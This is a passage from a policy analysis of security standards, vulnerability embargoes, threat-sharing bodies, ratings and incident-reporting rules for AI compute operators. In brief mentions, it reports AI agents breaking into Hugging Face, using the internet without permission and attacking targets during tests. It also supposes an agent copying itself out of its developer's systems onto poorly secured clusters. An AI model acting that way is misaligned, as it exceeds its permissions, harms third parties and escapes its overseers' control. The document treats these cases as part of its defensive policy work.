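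The standards' largest omission is independent checking. Many of the faults Nanos and colleagues found were in systems that their operators apparently believed were secure. A rule against active default partitions, for example, would help only if someone queried the fabric and checked the result.

### One standard or several tiers

A small neocloud that rents GPUs to startups can't reasonably build windowless rooms with two cleared staff always present. A standard it could afford would do little to stop an intelligence agency from stealing frontier weights. This is the basic argument for tiered standards, and RAND's five security levels already provide a scale. Tiers would also give developers a simple way to decide which sites may receive which models.

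One good argument against tiered standards is that operators competing on price may choose the lowest tier they can sell. Some clouds already rent out GPUs with error correction off. A second argument is that developers might classify too few models as needing the top tier, since they would pay for the extra protection and the SL5 draft lets each organization decide which of its models are capable enough to qualify.

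Labeling individual sites can also make a model seem more secure than it is, because a thief who can choose between copies can steal the one at an ordinary site rather than a top-tier one. A tier should therefore apply to a model and every site that holds a copy of it.

If an operator serves customers in different tiers and controls both secure and ordinary machines from one management plane, an intruder who enters through the ordinary machines may be able to reach the secure ones. To prevent this, the top tier would need its own management systems and staff accounts, which would remove some of the savings from running both kinds of service.

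The lowest tier matters even for developers that keep their weights elsewhere. Someone who stole a frontier model would need accelerators to run it, as would an AI agent that had copied itself out of its developer's systems, and either could use poorly protected clusters.

The best arrangement is probably a minimum standard for every operator, with stricter tiers for sites that hold valuable weights. The minimum should be a set of specific settings that an outsider can test, such as private InfiniBand partitions, closed BMC channels and login requirements for job interfaces. These cost little compared with the hardware, and even a small neocloud can manage them. The stricter tiers could then focus on expensive measures, such as shielding, staff vetting and special chips.

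Moving up a tier would still be slow. Thiergart and colleagues warn that operators can't add secure buildings and chip features at short notice. A developer that suddenly trains a much more capable model may have no operator with a suitable site. To avoid this, it has to choose some sites for the top tier years before it knows which models will need them.

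## Ways for operators to act together, and the evidence that they work

A voluntary standard changes little unless someone also warns operators about new flaws, checks their settings or refuses to buy from those that don't meet it. Companies and governments have started doing these things for AI infrastructure, but they have published almost no measurements of the results. The best evidence comes from older disclosure laws, information-sharing groups in other fields and experiments on web servers.

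### Advance notice of flaws

When a company publishes a flaw in its software, attackers learn about it at the same time as operators. Under an embargo, the company tells selected operators earlier, and they promise to keep the flaw secret until an agreed date. Nvidia has such a program, and Nanos and colleagues advise neoclouds to join it. Membership is one of the criteria for their ClusterMAX ratings, according to vCluster's *AI Cloud Providers · ClusterMAX™ Criteria Guide*. Nvidia's public disclosure policy, *PSIRT Policies* (2022), mentions "targeted communications" to customers but does not specify who can join the program or how much notice members get.

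Members that get early notice of a vulnerability can prepare and test an update during the embargo, then install it as soon as the embargo ends. If preparation takes ten days and installation takes five, two weeks' notice would cut the time from publication to protection from 15 days to five. It would barely help the operators that left the Nvidia Container Toolkit unpatched for nine months. On bare metal, the tenant usually installs that toolkit, so the warning has to reach the tenant as well as the operator.

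Operators gain even more if they are allowed to install the fix during the embargo. In September 2014, the developers of Xen, the hypervisor that Amazon's cloud then used, gave some large users advance notice of a flaw that could let one virtual machine read another's memory. Amazon restarted somewhat less than a tenth of its rented servers to install the fix before the flaw became public on October 1. Cloud providers that were not on Xen's advance notice list learned of the flaw only when it became public.

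Nanos and colleagues also report an argument against their advice. Friends on security teams told them that AI has made embargoes irrelevant. A new model usually reaches everyone at once, so if one researcher uses it to find a flaw, others will probably find the same flaw. Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of the Linux kernel, called keeping such flaws on a private list "a waste of time for everybody".

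This objection is more serious for longer embargoes. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study of about 200 secret exploits, Ablon and Bogart (2017) estimated that outsiders find 5.7% of such flaws within a year. At that rate, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw is 0.2% in two weeks and 1.4% in 90 days, the usual limit for researchers. If AI helped others find half of all flaws within a month, the chances would rise to 28% and 88%, so a 90-day embargo would usually fail, though two weeks' notice would still usually work. Nanos and colleagues mention that AMD recently held one researcher to 124 days.

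### Telling operators that they are exposed

The best experiment on warnings concerns Heartbleed, a flaw in the software that encrypts much of the web's traffic. It let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, sometimes including its secret keys. Three weeks after the flaw became public in April 2014, Durumeric and colleagues looked for servers that were still vulnerable and for the people responsible for them. They emailed a random half of these contacts immediately and the other half more than a week later (*The Matter of Heartbleed*, 2014). After eight days, the patching rate was 39.5% in the first group and 26.8% in the second, which had not yet been emailed.

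The random split matters because many operators in the second group fixed the flaw without being warned. A researcher who had emailed everyone and counted the fixes would have greatly overestimated the effect of the emails.

Heartbleed was also famous, and the fix was fairly simple. In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li and colleagues (2016) tested warnings about less dramatic problems, such as badly configured firewalls. Detailed messages sent directly to the responsible person worked best. They led an additional 11% of contacts to fix the problem, compared with those who received no warning, but most contacts still did nothing.

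Warnings might work better for AI clusters because there are only a few hundred rental companies, and each has customers it doesn't want to lose. SemiAnalysis used this pressure on slow providers, and none of them missed its 90-day deadline, a much better result than in either experiment. But SemiAnalysis had no comparison group, and its providers had volunteered for testing. Some repairs are also harder in a cluster, since new BMC firmware may require taking a server offline.

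A warning to operators as effective as the one about Heartbleed would still do little to protect model weights stored at several sites, because a thief needs only one unpatched site. If each of six sites independently has a 39.5% chance of fixing a flaw within eight days, the chance that all six do so is only 0.4%, compared with 0.04% without the warning. The warning would help more against the hijacking of computing power, because each patched machine is one fewer to hijack. It would reduce the number of vulnerable machines by about 17%.

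Warning other operators about a flaw also requires knowing which of them have it. *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, a brief from the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, points out that nobody systematically checks whether a flaw at one cloud also exists at others, even though clouds often use the same open-source software or similar designs. Cloud companies also don't publish all the flaws they can fix without their customers' help. In 2024, Microsoft and Google promised to assign CVE identifiers to the critical ones, but each company decides which flaws are critical. A flaw without a CVE identifier can't appear in the US government's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities.

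Outside researchers could fill some of this gap if operators encouraged them. Google's cloud business paid about $3.6 million for reported flaws in a year, according to the Atlantic Council. Nanos and colleagues know of only one neocloud, Together, that pays for reports, while the rest offer at most a contact address.

### Sharing incidents and threat information

Many industries have an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), which collects reports of attacks from its members and sends out warnings. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one devoted to AI, under the Department of Homeland Security. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the cybersecurity agency CISA, said the plan for the center was still a draft memo with no launch date (Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026)). The government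 does not appear to have launched the center since.

Part of the delay came from a wish not to duplicate private groups. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's own center, argues for using the existing centers in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. Andersen also wanted a design good enough that companies wouldn't later set up "a separate, parallel group", as Cybersecurity Dive reported, but companies started one within six months.

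The Open Secure AI Alliance began on July 27, 2026, less than a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It grew from about two dozen founding members to more than 120 organizations by August 4. That day it proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would accept confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, notify the organizations affected and look for recurring failures. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

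Reports of near misses could be especially valuable. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that when an agent tests a boundary and fails, the attempt never makes the news, even though other companies run similar agents. By early July, OpenAI knew that its agents had used the internet without permission. On July 31, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. An early warning from OpenAI might have led Anthropic to check its test environments sooner.

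OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined the alliance when it proposed SAFE. Late in August, OpenAI published an open letter, "A call for collective action on cyber defense", which Anthropic and much of the industry also signed. It urged companies to share what works. Nanos and colleagues found mostly clichés in the letter and said that the most vocal people on the subject have something to sell. A commitment to report near misses through SAFE or a similar body would have been more useful.

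The US government has made faster progress on sharing information about flaws than about incidents. On July 14, 2026, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws that AI systems find. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it, and companies take part voluntarily, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, its software collects reports, checks them and removes duplicates before they enter CISA's usual disclosure process. In Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), experts said that the government's promises were overblown but that the program could help organizations decide what to fix first.

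Evidence from other sharing groups is mixed. *Helping Hands* (Bouwman et al., 2022) studied a coalition of more than 4,000 volunteers who pooled information about online threats during the COVID-19 pandemic. The coalition's blocklist mostly repeated what security companies had already published. Existing detection systems already flagged 58.4% of the web domains on the list when the coalition added them. The figure was only 25.1% for domains related to COVID-19, the coalition's subject, but those domains made up less than 4% of the list.

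An AI sharing group would therefore probably add most by focusing on threats specific to AI infrastructure. Operators can get lists of ordinary scam sites elsewhere, but they are much less likely to hear that agents have taken over a package proxy, or that a mining program is hiding its GPU use from Ray.

Sharing can also collapse if a major contributor leaves. The Department of Homeland Security runs a system that automatically passes technical traces of attacks between companies and agencies. The department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of traces shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, mainly because one federal agency stopped contributing. An AI center without the three largest American developers would have a similar weakness from the start. Neither this audit nor the study by Bouwman and colleagues measured whether sharing reduced break-ins.

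### Trade secrets and antitrust law

Companies have understandable reasons to keep incidents to themselves. A report might reveal secrets to a rival, and regular meetings between competitors might look like collusion.

The risk to secrets depends on what companies share. Many useful warnings contain only a file name, an account name or a network address, and a rival would learn very little from these. A full account of how an agent escaped from a test is more sensitive, because it might reveal how the developer trains its models. An independent body could collect such accounts and pass on only the lessons, much as SAFE proposes.

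Companies also have to trust the people who receive their reports. Since January 2025, CISA has had a playbook for voluntarily reporting AI incidents and flaws, which explains what the agency may do with the reports. Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025) describes the playbook as the result of three and a half years of building trust, partly through joint exercises. That trust may be lost if the officials involved leave. CISA has nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, and the administration has proposed cutting about 867 more positions (MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*).

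US law already addresses much of the antitrust worry. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 then exempted such sharing from antitrust liability. It also keeps shared information out of public-records requests, preserves trade secret protection and limits how federal agencies can use the information, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025).

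But companies can't count on this law staying in force. It expired on October 1, 2025. Congress revived it in November, let it lapse again early in 2026 and has since extended it twice, most recently until December 11, 2026. A defense bill that the House has passed would extend it through 2035, but in early November the Senate had not begun debating its own version, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has held up a long-term renewal over free speech concerns (Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026)). Industry groups say Gold Eagle depends on the law too.

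The lapse in late 2025 seems to have had only a limited effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. This is weak evidence that antitrust law matters less than the industry groups say. Six weeks may have been too short for companies to change their habits, especially if they expected Congress to renew the law.

Some companies still worry about liability. The Department of Homeland Security recently created ANCHOR-CI to replace a council where companies and officials discussed threats, but the new council lacks the old one's liability protections. Health-ISAC, the health sector's threat-sharing center, says in *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* that industry leaders had relied on those protections to speak candidly.

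The 2015 law protects companies that share information about threats, but rival AI developers might still have an antitrust problem if they jointly refused to rent from careless neoclouds. They could reduce that risk by each deciding independently to require the same public standard.

### Contracts and public ratings

Nvidia sells accelerators to cloud companies and rents computing power from them. Nvidia (2026) publishes its terms as *NVIDIA Requirements for AI Clouds*, with the latest version dated September 1. The chapter *Security and Identity Management* (2026) lists 22 requirements, including that operators separate tenants' control planes and storage, put BMCs on a restricted network, and wipe drives and GPU memory between tenants. These rules would have prevented several of the faults that Nanos and colleagues found.

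Nvidia also expects operators to offer these services to all their customers. If they do, a startup with little bargaining power benefits from Nvidia's. Relying on one large customer's bargaining power is a promising way to spread common practice.

The terms have gaps, though. In the spring of 2026, the security chapter did not mention the internal channel between a server and its BMC, or zero-trust mode on Nvidia's own DPUs. Nvidia provides a test suite for many of its requirements, but where it has no test, operators assess themselves and Nvidia relies on a review. Nvidia has not published how many operators pass.

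A public rating can put pressure on an operator through all its customers at once. ClusterMAX exerts at least some of this pressure, since a provider's marketing team twice tried to get a security finding removed. SemiAnalysis also tells providers rated "Underperforming" how to move up, for example by getting a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate.

Operators may pursue a certificate without improving their security. Nvidia's terms allow a Type 1 SOC 2 report, in which an auditor assesses the design of a company's controls on a single date. Only a Type 2 report covers whether the controls worked over a period of time. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0* describes a provider that restricted harmless command-line tools, citing security, while running versions 1.16.2 and 1.17.4 of the Nvidia Container Toolkit, both of which a malicious container could escape from.

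Restaurant inspections show how ratings can improve without improving the outcome. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades, and inspection scores rose. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) also found a 20% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) used better data and found the same fall in neighboring counties that hadn't changed their grading. It pointed to a large salmonella outbreak that had hit the region before the grades were introduced.

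Ratings are harder to game if they depend on a cluster's actual settings rather than on paperwork. SemiAnalysis offers a free tool that compares the software on a GPU machine with a list of minimum safe versions, which it updates daily. But the tool covers only a small part of the ClusterMAX test, and it can't check anything hidden from customers, such as how staff access the management plane.

### Letting customers check for themselves

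Attestation would let a developer check each server before sending it weights, instead of relying on a contract or a rating. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to support TPM 2.0, a security chip that can record which software a server started and sign the record. Its security requirements don't include giving tenants access to those records. No operator has published how often such checks find a problem, so the benefit for AI clusters is still unknown.

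Certificate Transparency, a system used to secure websites, is an encouraging precedent. Under it, the companies that issue certificates proving a website's identity record those certificates in public logs. In 2015, Google used these logs to discover that Symantec had issued certificates for google.com without permission. Google's Chrome browser later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates. The logs worked because outsiders could read them and a powerful company was willing to act on what it found.

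AI operators could keep a similar log of the firmware on their servers. A fully public log would help attackers find servers with old firmware, so it would be safer to share it only with customers and auditors. Attestation can show that a server is running approved software, but it would miss some serious faults, such as an operator leaving the default InfiniBand partition active or giving a monitoring dashboard a key to every tenant's data. TEE.fail also demonstrated that someone with physical access can fake attestation reports.

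### Reporting rules and government contracts

Governments can require reports that companies would prefer not to make. The main US law is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), and the closest European equivalent is the NIS2 Directive.

| | CIRCIA | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | About 316,000 organizations in 16 sectors under the draft rule | Mostly medium and large organizations in 18 sectors, including cloud and data center companies |
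| First deadline | 72 hours after a company reasonably believes an incident occurred, or 24 hours after a ransom payment | 24 hours for an early warning |
| Later reports | Updates as new information appears | A fuller report within 72 hours and a final one within a month |
| State | Not yet in force | In force through national laws, which some countries adopted late |

CISA sent the final CIRCIA rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. The review was still under way on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027. The sectors it covers include information technology, so large neoclouds would probably have to report incidents, but many small businesses would be exempt, possibly including small neoclouds with poor security.

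CISA may struggle to use all this information. If each of the 316,000 organizations reported one incident every ten years, the agency would receive about 87 reports a day. Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026) describes complaints that the draft is too broad and conflicts with dozens of existing reporting rules. An operator with a small security team could spend the first days of an intrusion filling in forms for several agencies.

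The deadlines are also long compared with the speed of some recent attacks. Even NIS2's 24-hour warning could have arrived too late for another operator attacked at the same time as Hugging Face. But a report within three days could still have helped in cases like the Ray campaigns, which lasted months.

The best evidence on mandatory disclosure comes from US state laws that make companies tell people when someone has stolen their personal data. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared states before and after they adopted such laws between 2002 and 2009, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6.1%. This benefit is modest and may not carry over to CIRCIA. People who learn that their data was stolen can protect themselves, but under CIRCIA companies report to the government, which then has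 to warn others. NIS2 is closer to the state laws because companies must, where appropriate, also tell customers whose service an incident is likely to affect.

IAPS recommends that the Department of Homeland Security ensure CIRCIA covers the relevant AI data centers or, failing that, set up a voluntary reporting system for them. It also recommends requiring incident reports through government contracts. Most AI companies have no duty to report incidents. OpenAI, for example, did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it believed the attacker had acted alone. The government has been working on a contracting rule on incident reporting since 2023 and had planned to finish it in September 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September*. The rule would apply only to companies that seek government contracts.

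The institute's other recommendations drew on interviews and other input from 21 experts. NIST would develop an AI data center standard in phases, starting with current best practices. The defense research agency DARPA would hire two program managers, one for AI hardware security and one for physical supply chains. The Commerce Department would identify data center components that come from China and discourage operators from buying them. The DARPA and Commerce recommendations address attacks that a small operator could hardly prevent alone.

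IAPS expects incident reporting to encourage better security partly because companies want to protect their reputations. Reputational pressure would require customers to learn about the incidents, but SAFE and the 2015 law keep the details confidential to encourage companies to report. The Atlantic Council instead calls for policies that encourage or require cloud companies to be more transparent. Operators could combine the two approaches by reporting the technical details in confidence, telling every affected customer what happened, and publishing how long they took to fix the problem.
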